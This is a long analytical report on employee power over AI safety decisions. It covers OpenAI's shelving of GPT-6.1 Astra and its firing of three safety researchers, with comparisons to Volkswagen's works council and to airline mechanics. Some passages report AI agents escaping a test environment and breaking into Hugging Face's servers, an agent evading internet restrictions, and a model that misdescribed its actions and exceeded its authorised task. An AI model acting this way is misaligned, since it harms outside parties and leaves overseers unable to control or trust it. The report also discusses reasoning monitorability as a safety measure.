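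But governments can ignore a statement even more easily than employers can. Executives also gave up little by signing, because the statement did not require their own companies to slow down first. Advocates of safety unions want staff to enforce the more specific promises that companies made in September, such as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November fell short of that. OpenAI's staff could demand the missing access by a fixed date, and the assessors could say publicly whether they got it.

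## OpenAI in autumn 2026: a shelved model and three dismissed researchers

DeepMind's organisers want a union partly because they have no say in how Google uses their models. OpenAI's safety researchers influenced release decisions in 2026 because they ran the tests, but they had no vote. On 28 September the company shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done badly in those tests. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been urging the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, but they believe it was for their safety work.

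### Who can stop a launch

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the group almost no means of resisting. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without its participation, because the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can overrule leadership's decision. Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations under a policy on raising concerns.

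OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Even so, OpenAI could still tell a tester who objects to a launch that her objection no longer applies because of a competitor's release.

Anthropic has come closest to giving an employee a veto. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in May 2025, gave the final decision on deploying a model jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer could stop a launch by refusing to agree. Before deploying a model, the two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. But Anthropic gave the officer's job to a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, whose position is closer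 to an owner's than to a tester's. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

Under the 2025 text of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, accepts the case that the model is safe. Such a body can refuse approval, but the framework gives no individual member a veto.

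The summer's incidents led OpenAI to revise its rules. In July a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger thresholds. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, Critical for cybersecurity, but its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the 2025 version. By November the company had set out its two-stage safety review.

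### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in testing, it sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when doing so could be unsafe. It had improved in one respect, giving up less often when a task became hard.

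Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* could not identify. These faults matter to people outside OpenAI because an agent that exceeds its authority may end up on someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

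No published account names the person who made the decision or gives the advisory group's recommendation, and it is unclear whether the group handled the case. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model that misreports its work might fail an ordinary product standard first. Nobody has reported any bargaining, such as staff threatening to resign, refusing to prepare the launch or receiving something in return for their cooperation.

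The simplest explanation is that researchers flagged the problem and executives accepted their findings. If so, the testers had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, without having formal authority. But executives also had their own reasons to hold the model back. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so holding back the new model only delayed an improvement on it. Another rogue agent would also have been very embarrassing that month, because the company had just halted some training of its top models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

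An earlier warning had less effect. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite the New York Times. If it is accurate, staff had useful information in both cases, but executives acted on it only after a public disaster. The comparison is rough, because a failed test of a particular model is harder to dismiss than a complaint about how the company runs its tests.

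### The campaign for readable reasoning

The three researchers were trying to influence how OpenAI designs its models, which affects every later release. In late 2024 the company introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or automated monitors can read the chain of thought to catch a model planning something it should not do, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

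In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this "rare glimpse" into how AI agents make decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Such a model might be more capable, but it would be harder to supervise.

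The researchers wanted a joint commitment because a company that gives up a more powerful design has reason to worry that its rivals will adopt it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for such a commitment. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and he removed company secrets from the version he shared, by his account.

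These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The report mentions no threat by Balesni or his colleagues to resign or withhold work. They were trying to persuade executives, so they had influence only while executives were willing to listen.

Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack and had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI says one of its vice presidents wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

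On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", although he too warned of a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

The two sides do not seem to dispute the outline of what happened next. Security staff questioned the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, they found that the owner had set messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The two sides disagree about what the researchers had done wrong.

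| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear rules on sensitive information | They had raised safety concerns and worked with outside safety groups |
| Use of Signal | It was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Leaks | The investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | They gave no confidential information to anyone outside and were not The Information's source |
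| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI told her it was the reason; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Greenblatt also denies being the source. Korbak wrote that OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

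OpenAI has never said publicly what information the three mishandled. This makes its account hard to check and is the best reason to suspect a pretext. The company could be protecting a trade secret or its former employees' privacy, but it could give the same account if it had nothing to disclose. Its research leaders wrote that they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they consider this worse than a good-faith mistake. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) contains the full statement.

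Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not fire them simply for speaking out. All three had earlier criticised the company or the pace of AI development in public and kept their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI does. The investigation began with a real leak about the design of a valuable model, which almost any technology company would have tried to trace.

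Both accounts could be partly true. A company may discover a real violation and punish it more harshly because the employee has become inconvenient. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the case with similar violations by employees who caused no trouble, and only OpenAI has those records.

Earlier dismissals at OpenAI have made people more willing to believe the researchers. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI later dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came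 from three different employees this week*. These cases help explain why people are suspicious, but the facts of each differ, so they are weak evidence that the suspicion is correct.

### Agreement without a concession

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with colleagues elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules for working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Their recommendations did not include money or getting their jobs back.

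A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its public statement is also weaker than the researchers' request. They wrote that OpenAI must preserve the monitorability of its models, and OpenAI replied that doing so "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". An executive could honestly endorse that sentence and still adopt an opaque design after a competitor did. To make a real concession, the company would have to rule out particular designs or let an outsider check how much of a model's reasoning remained readable.

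Three weeks later, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They asked for answers by 13 November, but the letter, unlike a subpoena, did not legally require a response.

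Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of four assessors. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers objected to the conditions. One condition bars Apollo Research, another of the four, from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

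### What the company can do to its staff

OpenAI's researchers are scarce and expensive to replace, but the company can also harm them. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason is legal. A researcher who loses her job also loses her unvested equity and any say over the model she was worried about, even if she finds other work within days.

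The threat of dismissal also affects researchers who keep their jobs. Suppose a researcher has $1 million of unvested equity and thinks that talking to an outside safety group carries a 1% risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is $10,000. If she then sees three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody will explain, and now puts the risk at 10%, her expected loss rises to $100,000 even though no rule has changed. Clear rules would be little burden to OpenAI and would reduce her expected loss, which is why the letter's request for them matters. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but it is what we would expect from this calculation.

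The company also controls information. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. After that he could not see new test results, and his confidentiality obligations limited what he could say about the old ones. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", but nobody has reported a collective threat to resign on behalf of the three. The employees who threatened to leave in 2023 had a share sale to rescue and a job offer from Microsoft, while those in 2026 would have been risking their own equity over a dispute whose facts they did not know.

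Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten even the equity that employees had already earned. Vox reported that month that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. For example, a researcher with $2 million in vested shares and $1 million unvested would normally lose $1 million by resigning. Under the exit agreement, she could lose all $3 million if she resigned and kept the right to criticise OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company.

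After the Vox report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released most former employees from the promise. Even if never enforced, the terms could have kept people quiet, because departing employees had to decide whether to sign before they could find out whether OpenAI would enforce them.

Transformer also reported that four safety-minded employees who left that spring, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Jan Leike and Cullen O'Keefe, had apparently not signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. This fits Helen Toner's claim that staff feared what would happen to them if they opposed him. But people who distrusted Altman had good reason to leave anyway, and only Aschenbrenner of the four was reportedly fired.

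### A right to warn

The row over exit agreements led to an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed it, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many dangerous uses of AI were still legal.

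The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted a culture that tolerates open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who make confidential information public after other channels have failed. Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The lack of detail weakened the letter as evidence, although people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have offered more.

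Companies had an obvious reason to resist that last request. An employee who could publish trade secrets whenever she considered the internal process inadequate would have a powerful threat to use in disputes over pay as well as safety. The signatories tried to limit this risk by asking employees to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and by accepting that employees should raise concerns through an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed.

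### Would the law have protected them?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a danger, or using contracts or company policies to prevent such reports. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang, Balesni and Korbak would probably qualify, but a product engineer who found the same danger might not.

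The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as an AI model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

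A warning that OpenAI was failing to monitor agents capable of serious cyberattacks might meet that test. A general argument against designs that hide a model's reasoning is a harder case, because the danger lies in models the company may never build. A separate California law protects any employee who reports suspected law-breaking to the authorities or to a superior. That could help someone who complained about agents breaking into other organisations' computers, but not someone who complained about a lawful design choice.

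Protection under SB 53 also depends on whom the employee told. The Act covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to METR, Redwood Research or journalists. Balesni's talks with a senior executive could therefore be protected, but his talks with Greenblatt would not be, even if OpenAI had authorised them. The Act would probably not help the three if OpenAI could show that it fired them only because of how they handled information with outsiders.

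The researchers would have a better chance if they could show that their internal warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. In court, unlike in a public statement, the company would have to explain its claim of a "breach of trust" and produce evidence for it, and the researchers' lawyers could ask how it had treated other employees who used Signal.

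SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, unless a report accuses them of wrongdoing. The board therefore gets some information that does not depend on the chief executive, but the employee gets no power to delay a launch, and a model could reach customers before the directors next meet.

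## Volkswagen: what a works council with blocking power obtained

For decades, German employees have had the legal power to block certain company decisions, which the AI researchers protected by SB 53 lack. Economists can therefore compare companies where employees have more of this power with those where they have less, which nobody can yet do for AI companies. Volkswagen's employees have unusually strong rights even by German standards, and for about ten years the company's managers secretly paid the employees' leader.

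### Half the board and a vote on every new plant

Large German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints its members, sets their pay and can dismiss them. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board, a right known in law as codetermination. The shareholders choose the chair, who can break a tie. At Volkswagen, employees fill 10 of the 20 seats.

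Shareholders who vote together can therefore outvote labour on ordinary business, but at Volkswagen they have reasons not to. The state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, appoints two of the shareholders' ten directors, and its government wants to keep voters in work. Those two directors and labour's ten make a majority. The state also has 20% of the shareholder votes, which openDemocracy describes as a blocking minority.

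The Volkswagen Law, which privatised the company in 1960, also requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve any decision to open or relocate a plant. That means 14 votes, so at least four must come from labour's side even if every shareholder director agrees.

The works council is a separate body elected by employees at their workplace, though its members often sit on the supervisory board too. The employer needs its consent on matters such as working hours, leave schedules and the monitoring of staff. Its rights generally cover how a decision affects employees, not the decision itself. For example, Volkswagen's works council could refuse the overtime needed to build a new diesel car, but it could not reject the engine. A works council at a German AI company would have much the same power over working hours in the weeks before a launch, but no formal say on whether the model was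 safe.

### The chairman's bonuses

Klaus Volkert chaired Volkswagen's works council and was labour's chief representative on the supervisory board. Peter Hartz, the personnel director, paid him almost €2 million in special bonuses, according to The Local's *Former VW execs charged in corruption case* (2008). Company money also bought foreign trips and prostitutes for some labour leaders. WardsAuto puts the benefits Volkert was accused of demanding at €2.7 million, but that includes benefits for other representatives and his mistress.

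The affair came to light in June 2005, through allegations about suppliers' bribes and dummy companies. DW's *VW Verdict* reported that Hartz faced 44 counts of breach of trust and admitted initiating the bonuses. In January 2007 he received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. In February 2008 a court in Braunschweig sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison, and gave Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, a personnel manager who had arranged some of the trips, a one-year suspended sentence. According to Just Auto, the judge said Volkert knew he was getting the money only because he sat on the works council. Volkert and Gebauer appealed and lost.

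Volkert received a harsher sentence for taking the money than the man who paid him. German works council law makes it a crime to give a member special favours, but prosecutors have to use the general criminal law against a member who accepts them. The court convicted Volkert mainly of inciting breach of trust, which means getting a manager to misuse company funds. That charge treated Volkswagen as the victim, rather than the employees who had elected him.

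The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed* says the bonuses were meant to keep Volkert and other union representatives voting with management on strategic decisions, and Just Auto says they smoothed industrial relations. Spread over ten years, €2 million is about €200,000 a year, which is very little for a company of Volkswagen's size. It is unclear what the money changed, because Volkert might have supported the same plans without the bonuses, since a growing company usually needs more workers.

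Like the tester who sells her safety veto, Volkert was accused of making a deal at other people's expense, in his case the colleagues he represented. They could have voted him out only if they had known about the deal. Without knowing about it, they could not tell whether he had accepted a management plan as a fair compromise or for the bonuses.

### The board and the emissions fraud

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted rigging its diesel cars to cheat pollution tests, which it had been doing since 2007. At least 11 million vehicles carried software that hid nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the permitted amount. Employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's board, which had no seats for the people who breathed the exhaust.

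In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), a summary of their case on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen argued that the structure of the board had weakened its oversight. They say labour's directors are partly supervising themselves, because a supervisory board monitors the managers who monitor the employees. Shareholder directors, in their account, respond by settling business informally with executives, and the full board grows too large, meets too seldom and gets its papers too late to do its job.

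Elson and colleagues also argue that everyone with power at Volkswagen wanted growth. Ferdinand Piëch, who ran the company from 1993 to 2002 and then chaired the supervisory board until 2015, wanted to build the world's largest carmaker. His family and the related Porsche family controlled 50.7% of the votes with 31.5% of the equity. Piëch owned a tenth of their holding company, so his economic stake in Volkswagen was only around 3%, and he would have borne little of the cost of unprofitable expansion. Labour and Lower Saxony supported expansion because it created jobs. In their view, this left nobody on the board with the distrust of management that good oversight requires.

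Their best evidence of labour's power is a dispute in the spring of 2015, before the fraud became public. Piëch tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The premier of Lower Saxony, the head of the works council and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche all backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned instead. An executive at Volkswagen evidently needed labour's support to keep his job. But Piëch was unhappy with the company's performance, so the episode does not show that labour protected anyone from questions about emissions.

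The case against labour's seats is weaker than the case against the families and the state. Every German company with more than 2,000 employees has to give staff half the board seats, so those seats cannot by themselves explain why Volkswagen cheated. The claim that shareholder directors bypass the board is about common practice in such companies, and Elson and colleagues do not document a case in which this practice kept Volkswagen's directors from learning about the software. ECGI, a corporate governance institute, blames the cheating on aggressive expansion, a hierarchical culture and the close-knit group of family and state shareholders. It doubts that the German model of considering employees' interests contributed much.

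If labour had held no board seats, shareholders would have elected all the directors. The families had most of the shareholder votes, so Piëch would probably have faced a more obedient board.

Labour's seats help explain why nobody objected to the growth strategy. INSEAD Knowledge roughly agrees, saying that the board put the interests of shareholders and employees ahead of the company's long-term needs. Managers did not need to bribe labour's directors to support a plan that promised more jobs to the workers who elected them, and the secret bonuses had in any case come to light two years before the cheating began.

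The criminal courts have concentrated on management. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers over the fraud, and the longest sentence was four and a half years (Fortune, 2025).

### Consent in return for something else

Volkert's bonuses were illegal. Works councils also trade their consent for benefits to the workforce, and the law on this is much less clear. German lawyers call the bargain a *Koppelungsgeschäft*, or linked deal, when the benefit is unrelated to the matter that needs consent.

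*Zulässigkeit und Grenzen von Koppelungsgeschäften zwischen Betriebsrat und Arbeitgeber*, a legal dissertation on these deals, gives an example that reached a labour court in Hesse in 2005. A company had waited a long time for spare parts for an overdue repair job. When they arrived, it asked the works council to approve overtime. The works council would agree only if the company extended the temporary contracts of certain employees.

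Employers make linked offers too. A large carmaker in southern Germany reportedly said it might build a new gearbox at its existing site if the works council accepted much more flexible working hours.

For *Rechtsmißbrauch in der Betriebsverfassung* (2006), Rieble, Klumpp and Gistel asked 1,800 companies in the winter of 2004–05 about abuses by works councils. Of the 304 that replied and had a works council, 169 gave examples of what they considered abuse, and 40% of those (about 68 companies, or 22% of the 304) complained of linked demands. The survey cannot show how common such demands are, because it asked only employers, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. The researchers describe it as a picture of how managers felt.

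One works council agreed to Saturday shifts only in return for attendance bonuses, and another approved limits on smoking rooms only if the company released one more of its members from normal work. Another supported hairnets, which staff needed for hygiene, in return for free drinks in summer. Some works council members asked for bonuses or a company car for themselves.

If the hairnets protected customers, the works council was demanding something in return for accepting a safety measure, rather than for giving one up. In most of the other examples, the company bore the cost, or employees gave up some of their own rest for money. Works councils' consent rights exist to protect employees, so the councils rarely have a safeguard for outsiders that they could trade away. A release veto at an AI company, by contrast, would exist mainly to protect people outside the company.

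Rieble and colleagues consider a linked demand an abuse if it has no real connection with the purpose of the consent right. The right to approve overtime protects employees' health and free time. In their view, a works council may therefore ask for a later start the next morning, but not for a bonus, because money does not reduce fatigue. It may ask for new hires if the plant is permanently overloaded, but not if the company has a brief rush of orders.

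Courts have disagreed. In 1990 the regional labour court in Nuremberg allowed a works council to make its consent to overtime conditional on a bonus for working in noise. Defenders of such deals note that the law lists the permitted reasons for opposing an individual appointment but gives no such list for overtime. They conclude that a works council should be free to set its own terms, and add that a quick deal is often better for both sides than a lawsuit. Rieble and colleagues reply that employees' interests are not for sale, and that a demand can be abusive even if no statute expressly forbids it.

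Few of these disputes reach a judge, because a company that has agreed to a linked deal has little reason to challenge it afterwards. Even an employer who is sure that a demand is abusive generally can't go ahead without consent, because someone else would have to decide whether the employer was right.

### The conciliation board

A conciliation board, or *Einigungsstelle*, settles disputes over many of the matters that need the works council's consent. The employer and the works council appoint equal numbers of members and have to agree on an impartial chair. Koch writes in *Die Einigungsstelle nach dem BetrVG* that the board stops either side from blocking necessary decisions.

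The board gives the employer a better fallback, but a slow one. Suppose a company needs overtime to finish a repair job this month and earn €500,000. The board would approve the overtime, but only after six weeks, and late penalties would then reduce the income to €400,000. The company would therefore pay up to €100,000 for immediate consent. If there were no board and the job could not go ahead without overtime, the company would pay up to €500,000. But if the customer would cancel after two weeks, the board's approval would come too late, and the works council could again demand nearly the full €500,000.

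This gives a works council a reason to delay. Of the companies that reported abuse in the survey, 51% complained of delaying tactics, and some said works councils had obstructed the choice of a chair. When a company wants to restructure, appointing the board can take months in extreme cases. An AI company racing to launch would be in a similar position to the repair firm, because a fair ruling might come too late to help.

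Linked demands are rarer over individual appointments. The works council has a week to object, and only for reasons listed in the law, while the employer can often fill the post provisionally in the meantime. The council therefore has less to bargain with, because it has little power to delay an appointment.

### Effects on share prices, wages and investment

Volkswagen is a single, unusual company. In *Capital, Labor, and The Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2004) compared German companies in which employees held half the supervisory board seats with those in which they held a third. The first group traded at a 31% discount to the second. Companies with equal representation also employed more people and paid executives in ways that gave them less incentive to serve shareholders.

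Shareholders seem to have defended themselves by having the companies borrow more. When a company owes more to lenders, it has less cash for employees to bargain over.

The main difficulty is that the law requires equal representation only above 2,000 employees, so the comparison is also between large and small companies. Gorton and Schmid tried to separate the effect of representation from that of size statistically, but their estimate depends on how well they did so. An earlier version of the study, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000, revised 2002), put the discount at 26%. A lower share price also measures only shareholders' losses, some of which may have gone to employees as pay or job security.

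Research on productivity is mixed too. In a 1993 study of 68 companies, FitzRoy and Kraft found that the 1976 law extending equal representation had reduced productivity by almost 20%. In *Co-determination, efficiency, and productivity* (2004), they used better data and found that the same law had raised productivity.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) separates cause and effect more cleanly. Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation had to give employees a third of its supervisory board seats, whatever its size. A reform abolished this rule for small companies incorporated on or after 10 August that year, but kept it for existing ones. The paper compares companies incorporated in the two years before the reform with those incorporated in the two years after. It also uses limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check that company age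 was not causing the difference.

Having employees on the board made little difference to pay. Jäger and colleagues estimated that it raised a company's wage premium by 0.4% to 2.3%, and ruled out an effect above about 4%. In the United States, union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than other workers.

The study also tested for hold-up, which would be expected to discourage owners from investing. Instead, companies with employees on the board had more capital, and their output per worker was 2% to 8% higher. A summary of the working paper says their long-term capital stocks were 40% to 50% larger, but the published abstract says only that representation "if anything" increased investment.

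In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) review later studies, including several of their own, and find a similar pattern. A 1991 Finnish reform gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose rather more. A study of large French companies after a 2015 reform had similar results, even though French labour relations are more hostile. Ten major reforms across Europe had no significant effect on wage growth or national income per head, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

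None of this is good evidence that employees with a veto would refrain from hold-up. Most of the German companies in the 1994 comparison had fewer than 500 employees, and their shareholders could always outvote the employees' third of the board. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that codetermination has small effects partly because it gives employees little formal authority. Volkswagen's employees have half the seats, an ally in the state government and a veto over new plants, so the larger companies that Gorton and Schmid studied are a closer match. Even there, the studies measure what happened to shareholders and staff, not whether the companies' products became safer for the public.

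## Airline mechanics and coal miners: safety refusals during pay disputes

Aircraft mechanics in the United States can keep a plane on the ground by reporting serious damage, whereas Volkswagen's works council could refuse overtime but had no say over whether a car was fit to sell. The plane stays grounded until the damage is repaired. Mechanics can also report trivial faults or work slowly because their union is negotiating over pay, and passengers see a cancelled flight either way. In 2019 Southwest Airlines and American Airlines each accused their mechanics of disrupting flights to win a better contract. Mechanics at both companies said that managers pressed them to overlook damage, and there is good evidence for both sides' complaints.

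### Southwest: from 14 grounded aircraft to 62

Southwest's mechanics had been negotiating a new contract since 2012. The Railway Labor Act, which also covers airlines, forbids strikes and slowdowns until the two sides have exhausted mediation, and a federal board controls the pace of that process. This gave the mechanics a reason to apply pressure indirectly. Mechanics must still report faults throughout the process.

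In September 2018 members of the Aircraft Mechanics Fraternal Association (AMFA) voted down a draft contract with Southwest Airlines, and the union blamed the pay offer. Another round of mediation failed on 8 February 2019. Within days Southwest was short of aircraft, according to the complaint it filed against the union that month (Southwest Airlines, 2019). The airline needed about 717 of its 752 aircraft to fly its schedule, which left about 35 to spare. On an average day 14 were out of service, but the number reached 62 on 19 February and stayed above 35 every day from 13 to 27 February.

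Southwest's best evidence was the rise of roughly 400% to 500% in reports of minor problems in aircraft interiors. These included missing row numbers, although Southwest does not assign seats. The company also quoted mechanics' posts on social media. One warned that "a judge would eat your union alive", and another said, "Time to make some money!" Southwest chose these posts from a workforce of about 2,400, but they are hard to read as concern for passengers.

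AMFA denied that its members were acting together. The union told them that the law barred slowdowns, and reminded them in bold type of their duty to let passengers fly only on airworthy aircraft. Southwest called this coded encouragement, and said the same of the union's frequent use of the words "safety" and "compliance". Yet a Southwest executive had told staff that "compliance, compliance, compliance" would be their theme song for 2018.

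The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not take sides. On 8 March it wrote to both parties that a breakdown in their relationship "raises concern about the ongoing effectiveness of the airline's safety management system", as AJOT reported. That day AMFA responded to Southwest's lawsuit by announcing its own, for defamation, according to the Associated Press (2019). The two sides then agreed a contract, which made Southwest's case moot. Skift's *American Airlines Union Dispute More Disruptive Than 737 Max Grounding* (2019) says the mechanics got "a big raise". The raise is little evidence of whether the faults were serious, since Southwest had reason to pay to end the disruption either way.

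Southwest's figures put 62 aircraft out of service on the worst day, compared with about 14 on an ordinary day, so about 48 (77%) were above the usual number. Even if these figures are right, they don't show which aircraft were among the extra 48 or which ones mechanics grounded for money. Motive is also a poor guide to danger, because a mechanic who is angry about pay may look harder than usual and find a real crack.

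### What investigators found about managers

The unions dispute the baseline of 14 grounded aircraft a day. If managers had been discouraging reports for years, that number was too low, and part of the rise came from mechanics finally recording what they saw.

AMFA's lawyers, Seham, Seham, Meltz & Petersen (2018), had collected evidence for this in a letter to government auditors seven months before the dispute. They were arguing for their clients, but they quote FAA investigators at length. In Los Angeles, all but two of the Southwest mechanics interviewed felt under pressure about finding too many faults. Investigators in Dallas described "a culture of fear and retribution". After an inspector there reported substantial damage to an aircraft's rudder balance weight, managers questioned him about how and why he had noticed it. The problem turned out to affect the wider fleet. A supervisor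 in Las Vegas admitted under oath that he had told a mechanic to write up damage if he was worried about his licence, and had then told him, "If you're worried about your job, then I don't know."

The FAA still found no violation in the pressure itself at these three sites, apparently because nobody had shown that a mechanic gave in and released an unsafe aircraft. In Phoenix, it declined to investigate a mechanic's intimidation complaint because he had reported the damage anyway. On that reading of the rules, a mechanic has a case only if he gave in to the pressure, and to prove it he would have to admit releasing an unsafe aircraft.

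The FAA was stricter with American. In 2015 it confirmed that managers in Chicago had pressed mechanics to skip procedures and leave faults unrecorded, and that aircraft had returned to service when they were unairworthy or did not match their approved design. In Miami, managers moved a mechanic to taxiing planes after his reports about baggage compartments led to an aircraft being taken out of service. CBS News spoke to 26 mechanics from the two airlines for *FAA investigators assessing mechanics' complaints may be interpreting regulations differently*, and all of them were worried about pressure to cut corners.

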